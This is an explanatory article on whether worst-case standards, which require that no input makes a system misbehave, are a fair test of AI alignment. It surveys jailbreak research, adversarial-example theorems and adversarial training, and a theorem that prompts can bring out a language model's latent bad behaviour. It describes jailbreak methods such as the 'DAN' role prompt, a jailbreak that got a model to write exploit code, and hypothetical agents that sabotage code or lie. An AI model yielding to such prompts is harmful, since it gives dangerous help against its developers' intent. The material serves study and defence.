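# The objection that worst-case standards make every general AI system count as misaligned

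## The objection and the standards it concerns

In AI safety research, an AI system is *aligned* if it tries to do what its developers and users legitimately want. Researchers have not agreed on a test for this. Some count a system as aligned only if no input can make it behave badly. Others object that no *general system*, meaning one that accepts open-ended inputs and does useful work on most of them, can meet this standard. Humans would not meet it either, they add, so failing it shows nothing about a system. The dispute mostly concerns chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their users keep finding inputs that make them misbehave. It has taken place largely in papers and forum threads, but a version of it arose in June 2026 in a disagreement between an AI company and the US government over a commercial product.

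### Training, refusals and jailbreaks

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. It can then write about almost anything, including nerve agents, but has no settled tendency to help or to decline. In the second stage, the developers train this model on example conversations and then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, favouring useful answers to ordinary questions and refusals of harmful ones. A second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developers adjust the assistant until its answers score well on that prediction.

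This training covers a finite sample of conversations. How the assistant responds to every other possible input depends on how the training generalises, which nobody specifies in writing. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to do what its training or safeguards should prevent, and it generally works by making the request unlike the examples on which the model learned to refuse. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2024), said that it is fairly easy to make a model look aligned. GPT-4 will refuse to explain how to end all humans, but there are "a million and one ways" to ask the same thing, and some of them still get an answer. Carlini compared this to image classifiers, which have the simple goal of labelling pictures correctly. Their bugs were trivial to find, but researchers still found it very hard to produce defences that worked. Inputs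 that someone has deliberately found or altered so that a learned system gets them wrong are called *adversarial examples*.

Developers no longer rely on training alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its November update, describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure matters less. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the safeguards for one assistant, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, added classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block suspect exchanges), and analyses usage afterwards for patterns of misuse. The model by itself may answer a request that the finished product blocks, so what "the system" does on a given input depends on which of the two is meant, and a verdict on one may not apply to the other.

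### Three standards

Let $X$ be the set of all inputs that a system accepts. A *failing input* is an input on which the system behaves unacceptably, whether or not anyone would ever find it. Let $F$ be the set of failing inputs. The *worst-case standard* requires that there be none:

$$F = \emptyset, \quad \text{that is, for every } x \in X \text{ the behaviour on } x \text{ is acceptable.}$$

The *average-case standard* concerns ordinary use. If $D$ is the distribution of inputs that ordinary use produces, then the chance of drawing a failing one must be at most some small number $\varepsilon$:

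$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[x \in F] \le \varepsilon.$$

Security engineers are more used to a standard about attackers. A *bounded attacker* is one with stated limits on time, money, skill and access. Lump those limits together as a budget $t$. The bounded-attacker standard is then

$$\text{for every attacker } A \text{ with resources at most } t: \quad \Pr\,[A \text{ finds some } x \in F] \le \varepsilon.$$

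Language models pick each word at random according to computed probabilities. Under plain sampling, every word has some positive probability, so every prompt has some chance of leading to an unacceptable answer. If any chance above zero made an input count as failing, all inputs would fail and the objection would hold trivially. A fair version of the worst-case standard therefore counts $x$ as a failing input if the chance of unacceptable behaviour on $x$ exceeds some fixed threshold $\delta$.

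The three verdicts can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an assistant behaves impeccably except that it supplies a nerve-agent recipe when a request for one ends with ten particular words in a particular order, which are gibberish to any reader. Suppose also that its vocabulary has 50,000 words, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-word endings, and that $\varepsilon$ is one in a million.

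The assistant fails the worst-case standard because a failing input exists. It passes the average-case standard because no ordinary user will type those ten words. Under the bounded-attacker standard, the same assistant can pass or fail depending on the attacker. Someone who guesses blindly a trillion times has about one chance in $10^{35}$ of hitting the right ending. But suppose the service also displays how probable a refusal was, and this figure drops a little whenever the next word in the sequence is correct. Then the attacker can find the words one at a time, in at most $10 \times 50{,}000 = 500{,}000$ tries. The assistant therefore fails against an attacker with a budget of 500,000 tries. With a budget of 10,000, the attacker has about three chances in a hundred trillion of finding all ten words, and the assistant passes.

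The average-case verdict can also change without any change to the assistant. If the successful attacker posts the ten words online, curious people will paste them in, and a formerly rare input will become part of ordinary use. This changes $D$, so the pass may turn into a fail.

The standards can be ordered by strictness. A system with no failing inputs is safe from all attackers, whatever their resources. A system that is safe from attackers who can make at least one attempt also meets the average-case standard at the same $\varepsilon$, because an attacker can type what an ordinary user would type and succeed with probability equal to the average failure rate. If a fraction $p$ of ordinary inputs fail, then at least one of $n$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is close to $np$ when $np$ is small. For example, an assistant that fails once in ten million ordinary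 conversations meets an average-case standard of one in a million. An attacker who holds ten thousand such conversations has about one chance in a thousand of causing a failure, so the assistant fails the bounded-attacker standard at the same threshold even when the attacker uses only ordinary inputs.

The average-case and worst-case standards also differ in what a test can establish. A developer can estimate an average by sampling. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's published account of how it tested the model) reports high rates of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests and low rates of refusal on benign ones. These rates are averages over test requests, not real traffic. Testers can show that a system fails the worst-case standard by finding a single bad input, but they cannot show that it meets the standard by searching and finding none.

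Carlini had run into this problem in an earlier experiment. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested how far models tuned to be helpful and harmless stay that way when a user constructs the worst input possible. The models behaved as intended on ordinary inputs, and the automated text attacks then available could not reliably break them. But the team found failing inputs by brute force in cases where those attacks had found none, and concluded that the failure of current attacks did not prove the models safe. Models that also accept images were much easier to break. By altering the image, the team could induce arbitrary behaviour of the kind the tuning was meant to suppress.

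### The argument in steps

The objection is an argument against using the worst-case standard as a test of alignment. In full it runs:

1. Every general learned system has failing inputs.
2. Human beings have them too, and yet we call some human beings well-meaning.
3. A standard that nothing can meet separates no good system from a bad one.
4. So failing the worst-case standard is no evidence of misalignment.

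Step 1 is limited to "general" systems because some simpler programs can meet the worst-case standard. A pocket calculator has no failing inputs of the relevant kind, and neither does a chatbot that answers every message with "I can't help with that". The standard therefore ranks both above every assistant that anyone would want to use. Step 1 is partly a mathematical claim and partly an empirical one, and the next two sections test it, first for learned systems with high-dimensional inputs and then for language models. The section on human susceptibility to manipulation examines step 2. The section on whether to give up a standard that nothing meets covers steps 3 and 4, and the sections after it examine possible replacements.

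Step 4 follows from step 1 without step 2, the comparison with humans, because if all general systems fail, then failing is uninformative. The comparison makes a separate point about what "misaligned" means, which is that we ordinarily call people well-meaning even though they would do something terrible in some circumstances. Someone who thinks we should hold software to a stricter standard than people could reject the comparison and still accept the rest of the argument. Conversely, if engineers one day built a general system with no failing inputs, step 1 would be false, but it might still be odd to call every system that has some misaligned.

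The inference to step 4 is sound on a narrow reading. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is likelier under the first. Let $E$ be the fact that a given general system has at least one failing input. If step 1 is true, then

$$\frac{\Pr[E \mid \text{misaligned}]}{\Pr[E \mid \text{aligned}]} = \frac{1}{1} = 1,$$

and learning $E$ should leave everyone's opinion where it was. But $E$ is a very thin fact. That a bored teenager got a nerve-agent recipe in ten minutes by asking politely is a much richer one, and nothing in steps 1 to 3 implies that an aligned system would be just as likely to produce it. Much of the disagreement turns on whether people who cite jailbreaks are citing the thin fact or the rich one.

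### Three versions from its proponents

An early version of the objection appeared in February 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. ChatGPT was a few months old, and users were trading prompts that got it to break its rules, such as the "DAN" prompt, which told it to play a character who could "do anything now". The post's author disagreed with some people concerned about AI risk who cited these prompts as proof that OpenAI could not align its own product. The author argued that tricks that get a model to explain bomb-making are "techniques for misuse, not examples of misalignment in the model itself", because the user engineers the outcome and the model is not pursuing an unintended goal of its own.

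The author then argued that a system that never does what its creators dislike, even when the end user wants it to, would have to meet a higher standard than we set for kitchenware, and one that is "not even a bar met by people". Con artists, politicians and salespeople regularly trick people into acting against their own values, yet the author would still consider "my grandmother aligned from a notkilleveryonist perspective" ("notkilleveryonist" is forum slang for being concerned with whether AI kills everyone). This argument is nearly all of step 2. The post also relies heavily on a separate distinction between *misuse* (harm that a person causes through the system) and *misalignment* (harm from the system's own tendencies), and it does not claim that learned systems unavoidably have inputs on which they fail.

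Steps 1 and 3 are easier to find in a 2025 comment by Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who writes on the forum in a personal capacity. Turner was answering a proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues for research on "eliciting bad contexts". They imagined an AI agent that behaves innocuously in one context while in some sense "knowing" of another in which it would sabotage code or lie. They wanted a method for finding the second context from the first, and described this task as finding a string that produces a bad result when run through the same model. Such a method would be relevant to *inner misalignment*, the possibility that a system has learned a different goal from the one its training was meant to instil.

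Turner worried that such a string would nearly always exist. With enough optimisation over the input, it seems possible to make any language model say anything, and Turner cited a measured scaling law to support this. In that case, "solving inner misalignment" seems "meaningless" if it is defined as ensuring that not "a single context" may lead to bad behaviour. This objection is much narrower than the 2023 post. Turner said only that the research cannot be trying to rule out the mere existence of bad contexts, not that such contexts are uninteresting or the user's fault. Irving agreed that this was a problem and asked for a definition that also restricted the inputs.

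Anthropic made the same kind of argument as steps 1 and 3, but about whether a product was fit for sale rather than whether it was aligned. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report of a single narrow jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, whereas a *universal jailbreak* unlocks a whole class of harmful ones. The company suspected that no provider could currently achieve perfect jailbreak resistance. It argued that if regulators treated one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the leading developers.

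Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its account of the government's standard was partly guesswork because, by Anthropic's description, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Its supporting evidence concerned bounded attackers. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later said the reported technique had led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, and that several weaker models could do the same. The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The classifier still didn't block every attempt, and the additional flagging was a small step toward the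 chatbot that refuses everything.

### What people conclude from it

People who accept something like the four steps draw different conclusions from them. The strongest is that jailbreaks are no evidence about alignment at all. The 2023 post comes close to this, but the argument from failing inputs does not establish it, because that argument rules out only the bare existence of a failing input as evidence. The stronger conclusion also requires a distinction between misuse and misalignment, which is less clear than it looks. One reader of the post observed that a stolen phone ideally should not unlock when the thief shows it an adversarial image, even though the thief is now the end user and wants it to unlock. Alignment as defined above includes what developers legitimately want. An assistant that provides a nerve-agent recipe does what its user wants against its developer's wishes, and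 calling this misuse does not show that the developer succeeded in giving the system the intended disposition.

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post from early 2026, argues the opposite. It sets aside borderline requests and considers only flagrant ones, such as requests for nerve agent recipes. According to the post, the models apparently know that these requests are wrong, no human rater ever marked such a recipe as a good answer, and companies have strong commercial reasons to fix the problem, yet jailbreaks keep working. The post infers that training taught the models narrow substitutes for the rule "don't help people cause serious harm", which work on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. This argument relies on how little effort jailbreaks take rather than on the worst-case standard, so replying that every system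 fails on some input does not answer it.

A more moderate conclusion is that jailbreaks are evidence against a system's alignment, but that a system can have some and still qualify as aligned. A commenter on the 2026 post argued that jailbreaks show alignment is "imperfect", and that the open question is how perfect it needs to be. On this view, alignment is a matter of degree, and someone still has to specify how to measure it and how much is enough for a given purpose.

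Turner concluded that the standard needs restating, because the same test with a lower pass mark would still count the wrong thing. A tally of $F$ would not distinguish between two assistants with equally many failing inputs, even if only a supercomputer could find one assistant's failures and the other's turned up in long, friendly conversations. Another commenter on the 2026 post drew a comparison with cryptography, where every system has an input that defeats it, the correct password. Nobody regards that as a flaw if the password is hard enough for an attacker to find.

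## Whether failing inputs are unavoidable in high dimensions

Step 1 of the argument is that every general learned system has failing inputs. Much of the relevant mathematics comes from work on image classifiers, which receive each picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in total, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

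Adversarial examples are easy to make in this setting. Developers train a classifier by calculating how to adjust its parameters to reduce its error on labelled pictures. As the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, an attacker can do the same calculation for the pixels and nudge each one in the direction that increases the error. People don't notice the change, but the classifier may give the picture a different label with great confidence. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that labelled 94.78% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but 0% once an attacker could shift every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

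Researchers first demonstrated such attacks in 2013, and new attacks then broke most of the proposed defences. In 2018 several groups asked whether the vulnerability came from a defect in training, which better training should remove, or from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If it came from the geometry, every classifier would have it, and step 1 would be close to proven.

### Why rare errors are close to almost everything

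The geometric argument relies on *concentration of measure*. In a high-dimensional space, almost every point lies close to any set that is not vanishingly small. The simplest version assumes that each of the $n$ numbers in an input is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, and that a share $\mu < 1/2$ of all inputs are errors. $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that one such draw is at most $t$.

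Take the simplest shape that the set of errors could have, a half-space: the classifier errs whenever the first number, $x_1$, exceeds some $t$. Then

$$\mu = \Pr[x_1 > t] = \Phi(-t), \quad \text{so} \quad t = -\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

An input with $x_1$ below $t$ has to move a distance $t - x_1$ to become an error. Half of all inputs have $x_1 \ge 0$, so these inputs lie within $t$ of an error.

Real errors may have any shape, but other shapes only make things worse for the defender. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, no set with the same share $\mu$ has fewer inputs within a given distance of it than a half-space does. So for every classifier, however it works inside,

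$$\text{median distance to the nearest error} \le -\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula, but it does affect the length of a typical input, which is about $\sqrt{n}$, or 388 for the 224-pixel picture. At an error rate of 1%, half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error, which is 0.6% of the typical length. Cutting the error rate to one in a million increases that distance only to 4.75, or 1.2%, and at one in a trillion it is 7.03, or 1.8%. For the median distance to reach 10% of the typical length, the error rate would have to be around one in $10^{329}$.

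Errors this close are still very hard to hit by accident. A random step of length 2.33 is spread over 150,528 dimensions, so it typically moves the input only about 0.006 toward the error. An attacker who knows the direction of the error can move the input the full 2.33 that way.

A draw from this Gaussian looks like television static, so the calculation does not apply directly to photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, therefore added Gaussian noise to real pictures. The theorem holds exactly for these noisy copies, whatever photographs in general are like. For one picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, noise with a typical size of 31.4 made the classifier give a particular wrong label to 0.1% of the copies. If the errors formed a half-space, the nearest error would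 be 0.246 away from the clean picture. The team found an error at 0.189. Most of their test pictures came out near the half-space prediction, so the classifiers' ordinary mistakes on noisy pictures largely explain the small distances.

### What the inevitability theorems assume

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), studied a task simple enough to analyse completely. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point is on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on another 20 million. They then searched along the spheres for errors and found them. The nearest error they could find to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest pair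 among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

They proved that if a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to an error is at most of the order of $-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, which is the Gaussian result rescaled to a sphere of radius 1. They also trained 60 networks of three designs. Where the error rate was high enough to measure, the errors were about as far away as the theorem allows, so the networks' boundaries were close to the best possible for classifiers that make that many mistakes.

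Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved from spheres to the unit cube, where pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1 actually lie. Their theorem has no assumption about error rates. It requires instead that the members of a class are not too densely packed. Let $U$ be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, where 1 is the density of an even spread over the whole cube. Choose a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. With probability at least

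$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi r^2}}{2\pi r},$$

a random member of that class either has the wrong label already or gets one after a change of length at most $r$. If the class fills half the cube evenly, then $U = 2$, and a change of length 1 is enough for more than 99.9% of its members. The diagonal of the cube for a 224-pixel picture is 388.

A third group, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), replaced the assumption about density with one about where pictures come from. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, they assumed that a smooth generator turns $d$ random Gaussian numbers into a picture, meaning that changing those numbers by a distance $s$ changes the picture by at most $Ls$. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, then for over 80% of them a change of length $2L$ is enough to alter the classifier's label. After rescaling, a typical picture has a length of at least $\sqrt{d-1}$,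 so the change is small relative to the picture when $d$ is large. This holds for every classifier, including human vision and any classifier that makes no mistakes.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves the most general of the 2018 results. It assumes only that distance between inputs can be measured, and that every set containing half of the inputs has nearly all the others within a distance $b$ of it. Suppose that a classifier errs on more inputs than this "nearly all" leaves out. If half of the inputs were further than $b$ from every error, all the errors would have to be among the few inputs further than $b$ from that half, and there are too many errors for that. So more than half of the inputs are within $b$ of an error, and applying the assumption again puts nearly all of them within $2b$. The argument covers spheres, Gaussians,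 cubes and strings of symbols. An "error" can be any undesired event, so the result would apply equally to unacceptable behaviour.

### What they leave open

The theorems define failure differently. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what the classifier's answer on the altered input is compared with: its answer on the original, the correct answer for the original, or the correct answer for the altered input. These definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original and the alteration is too small to change the correct answer. Otherwise they can differ greatly. Any rule that tells cats from dogs has to change its answer somewhere between them, and the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues counts every such change as a failure, even when the new answer is right. Shafahi and colleagues compare the new label with the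 class of the original picture, so they too can count a correct answer as a failure. So can the limits in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which apply even to classifiers with no errors on unaltered inputs, because if an attacker can turn a cat picture and a dog picture into the same image, no rule can return the original label for both.

Under the worst-case standard, the system's behaviour on an input must be acceptable for that input, and both Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues define errors in this way. But they assume an error rate above zero, which already implies at least one failing input, so using their theorems to prove step 1 would be circular. The theorems show where failing inputs are if there are any, and they don't apply to a correct rule with no errors.

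A learned system can arrive at such a rule. Gilmer and colleagues tried a second design whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, so it can represent the right answer to the spheres problem exactly. With the same 50 million training points, it learned a correct rule and had no failing inputs. With one million, it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet 325 of the 500 numbers that determine its boundary were outside the correct range. They also started this network at a correct solution and continued training it. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Training minimizes average loss, and in this case a slightly lower average came at the expense of a perfect rule. That is a plausible reason why trained networks tend to have some errors, but the 50-million-point result shows that such errors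 are not inevitable.

The other assumption, that the data spread widely through the space, is at least as doubtful. Suppose a class fills only a smaller cube, with sides half as long. Its density is then $2^n$, a number with about 45,000 digits when $n$ is 150,528. The formula of Shafahi and colleagues then gives no guarantee for changes shorter than about 129. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures as about 130, so an attacker allowed to make changes that large could swap in a different photograph. Real classes probably occupy far less of the cube than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. In one experiment by Shafahi's group, handwritten digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions were much harder to attack than small photographs with 3,072, so the variety of the pictures mattered more than the number of dimensions. The group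 concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed".

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that, roughly, a classifier can withstand changes of length $r$ only if almost all the data lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. A robust classifier does exist if the classes are also more than $2r$ apart. Without that separation, two classes might occupy the same small region. The researchers infer that natural images might well satisfy these conditions, because people recognise photographs despite small changes. Their proof gives no general method for finding the classifier.

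Measurements also suggest that something other than geometry limits today's networks. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors covering 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Fawzi and colleagues studied CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They calculated that for a quarter of the pictures, a change of 10% of the picture's length, measured as a vector of pixel values, must be enough to change any classifier's answer. For the ordinary networks they tested, a change of about 0.02% was enough. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere bound "a warning about geometry" and expresses doubt that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself.

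Failing inputs may exist partly because networks rely on patterns that people do not notice. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts an experiment in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial examples, such as birds altered to pass for bicycles and labelled as bicycles. The network then did well on ordinary pictures, so the alterations must have contained real information about the labels. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that natural pictures of a given class vary along about 20 dimensions, while the inputs a network confidently assigns to that class vary along some 135,000 of the 150,528 dimensions of the input space. Many of those inputs look like noise to people. The search for them started from random noise, so the high figure partly restates the known fact that small changes can make a network confidently classify almost any input as a cat. Even so, a network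 that misclassifies such inputs fails the worst-case standard, and theorems about small changes to typical pictures do not cover them.

A classifier could also avoid wrong labels by answering "I don't know" on unfamiliar inputs. Shafahi and colleagues list this among the ways around their theorems, but note that an attacker can then alter ordinary images so that the classifier answers "I don't know" to them too. The chatbot that refuses everything is an extreme version of this solution.

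### What adversarial training gains and costs

The best-studied defence is adversarial training. For each picture $x$ with correct label $y$, the developer searches for the change $v$, up to a permitted size $r$, that raises the network's loss $\ell$ the most. The developer then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|v\| \le r} \ell(\theta, x+v, y) \right].$$

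The network now has to get a small ball around each picture right instead of a single point, which generally takes a larger network. When this works, the remaining attacks start to make sense to people. To change the label of a handwritten 9, an attacker has to erase part of its loop, and the result really does look like a 4 or a 7. (Similar alterations to photographs can sway human viewers too.)

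Adversarial training makes photograph classifiers much more robust, but they still mislabel many pictures under attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the most robust of them labelled 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.28% under attack with the same permitted shift of 8/255 that reduced the ordinary network's score to zero. The best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of unaltered pictures correctly. On ImageNet, with half the permitted shift, 30 robust classifiers averaged 73.12% on unaltered pictures and 46.69% under attack. Ordinary training of the same architectures gives about 8.5 points more on unaltered pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements of some ImageNet classifiers, including one from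 2024 that scored 79.1% before the attack and 53.1% under it.

Scores under attack are upper limits on a model's robustness, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. The review *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that two researchers re-evaluated more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks and found most of the earlier scores over ten points too high. It also describes a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When scored by the worst result across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of change that the developer chose in advance, but the worst-case standard is not limited to those kinds.

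Researchers have disagreed since at least 2018 about whether scale would fix this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, expected training by gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" that a powerful enough intelligence could find. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work given a large enough network and enough data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, which quotes the exchange, leans towards Christiano. Newer results from Salvatore and colleagues give both views some support. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones assigned their labels to lower-dimensional sets of inputs, closer to the sets of natural pictures, but even the most robust were very far from matching them.

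### From pictures to text

Nobody can change a word by 0.6%, so for text the natural measure of distance is the number of words changed. Mahloujifar and colleagues cover this case on the assumption that each word is an independent draw. If a share $\mu$ of all $n$-word inputs fail, then at least half of the inputs are within

$$\sqrt{n \ln(2/\mu)}$$

word changes of a failing one. For inputs of 1,000 words and a failure rate of 1%, that is 73 words. At one failure in a million it is about 120. For inputs of 100,000 words and a failure rate of 1%, it is 728, or less than one word in a hundred. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a power of the input's length.

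But drawing words independently produces nonsense. Sensible text makes up a tiny fraction of all word sequences, and robust rules can exist when inputs are concentrated in this way. Applying the theorem to real prompts therefore requires an argument that they are spread out enough, which the 2018 paper does not give.

How close a failing input is to a harmless one also matters less for a chat assistant. Someone who doctors a photograph usually wants it to pass as innocent, so they have to keep the change small. A person typing to an assistant can send anything, and doesn't need to start from a harmless message and replace 73 words. An assistant fails the worst-case standard if a failing input exists anywhere, and these theorems assume that one does. The theorems are more relevant to assistants that accept pictures, which Carlini and colleagues found much easier to break than text-only ones.

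The spheres experiment applies to AI assistants better than the theorems do. A network passed 20 million random tests and still had errors close to typical inputs, so an assistant that handles millions of ordinary requests without a failure could still fail on requests close to them, though this doesn't mean that every assistant would. Salvatore and colleagues expect good behaviour over all possible images and texts to be even harder to achieve than robust vision, but they are extrapolating from a decade of difficulty with images.

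Adversarial training is also harder to automate for text than for images. Developers of image classifiers assume that a slightly altered picture keeps its label, so they can generate attacks automatically and already know the right answer to each. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argued that this shortcut is unavailable when the label is a judgement of how good a situation is. The same applies to prompts, where adding the word "not" can reverse which replies are acceptable. People would have to judge each altered input, which is slow and expensive, and the commenter worried that adversarial examples may fool human judges too.

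## Whether language models can always be prompted into bad behaviour

The theorems about pictures assume that a classifier makes some errors, and then show how close those errors are. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that a language model has some tendency to behave badly, possibly one too rare for anyone to have seen, and proves that under certain conditions some prompt will bring it out. This does not prove that jailbreaks are unavoidable, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

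### A prompt as evidence

A model trained on the internet has learned from helpful people and from vicious ones. Wolf and colleagues therefore write the model's probability distribution over texts, $P$, as a mixture of two parts:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

$P_-$ produces ill-behaved text and $P_+$ produces well-behaved text. The weight of $P_-$ before any prompt is $\alpha$, which alignment training makes small. The split describes the model's outputs, and $P_-$ is not a part of the network that anyone can locate.

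Suppose you receive an anonymous letter that either a kind person or a spiteful one may have written. Every spiteful sentence you read makes the second author more likely, and changes what you expect in the next paragraph. A prompt $s$ has the same effect on the mixture. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad part after the prompt are

$$\frac{\text{weight of } P_-}{\text{weight of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

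A prompt that is a thousand times more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ multiplies the odds of $P_-$ against $P_+$ by a thousand, and the model's reply then comes from the mixture with these new weights.

Suppose the bad part starts at odds of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt multiplies those odds by $e$, about 2.7. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so 14 sentences are enough to reach even odds, and 19 give the bad part a weight of over 99%. If further training makes the starting odds a million times smaller, one in a trillion, the number of sentences needed for even odds only doubles, to 28.

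### The theorem and its conditions

Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good). Their theorem has these conditions:

- The bad part has some weight, so $\alpha > 0$.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. However long a text sampled from $P_-$ already is, its next sentence must on average raise the logarithm of the odds by more than some fixed $\beta > 0$.
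- The bad part stays bad. After every possible prompt, the average score of its next sentence is at most some $\gamma < 0$.

Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. A prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences is long enough.

The proof builds the prompt by sampling sentences from the bad part, $P_-$. After $n$ sentences, the log of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ is on average more than $\beta n$, so at least one prompt of that length has a log-ratio above $\beta n$. After that prompt, the model's average score differs from the bad part's by at most $2\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}$, a bound that shrinks exponentially with the prompt's length.

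The theorem guarantees only that prompting can make the model about as bad, on average, as its bad part, $P_-$. If $P_-$ gives a terrible reply (score $-1$) 65% of the time and a perfect one (score $+1$) otherwise, its average is $-0.3$, and no prompt is guaranteed to push the model's average below that. A part that is mildly rude every time could have the same average, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases, although only the first includes terrible replies.

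The theorem requires a part of the model that stays bad once a prompt has switched it on. This condition is easy to overlook. The paper's abstract describes the result as covering "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model", within the limits of the framework. Suppose a model produces one bad sentence in a million at random, whatever came before it. Bad behaviour then has a positive probability after every prompt, but no prompt can raise that probability. The theorem does not apply to this model, because it has no part that stays bad. It produces $n$ bad sentences in a row with probability $10^{-6n}$, whereas a model with a lasting bad part, however small its weight, would produce such runs far more often for large enough $n$.

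Wolf and colleagues have some evidence that real models have such modes. They could not extract the bad part of Llama 2 13B chat, an assistant whose weights are public, so they fine-tuned a copy on disagreeable statements as a stand-in. When they gave the original model prompts sampled from the copy, its replies turned disagreeable after about three sentences of prompt, close to what their fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ implied. Putting the model's default instructions to behave well before the prompt delayed this by about one sentence. For the two behaviours they studied, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, they estimated that the bad part's starting weight was between one in ten trillion and one in 66 million, and that $\beta$ was between 5 and 20. Those values imply prompts of roughly one to six sentences.

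These are unpleasant opinions, though, and developers have put much more work into training models to refuse requests for weapons. The estimates also depend on how closely the stand-in resembles the real $P_-$. The team tentatively found that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the assistant than in the same model before alignment training. They conjecture that, if this holds in general, training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

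The paper also covers conversations, where a refusal by the model becomes part of the text it continues and so counts as evidence for the good part. The user then has to write more than they would in a single prompt, because they must also outweigh the model's replies.

### A dispute over the theorem

In 2026 a commenter on LessWrong cited the theorem as solid mathematical proof that jailbreaking can only be made harder, never fixed. On this reading, if a model has any chance of doing something, a suitable prompt can push that chance arbitrarily close to 1. Another commenter, the one who compared failing inputs to passwords, called it "a silly proof" that, as they understood it, showed only that you can get a model to repeat something it has already said.

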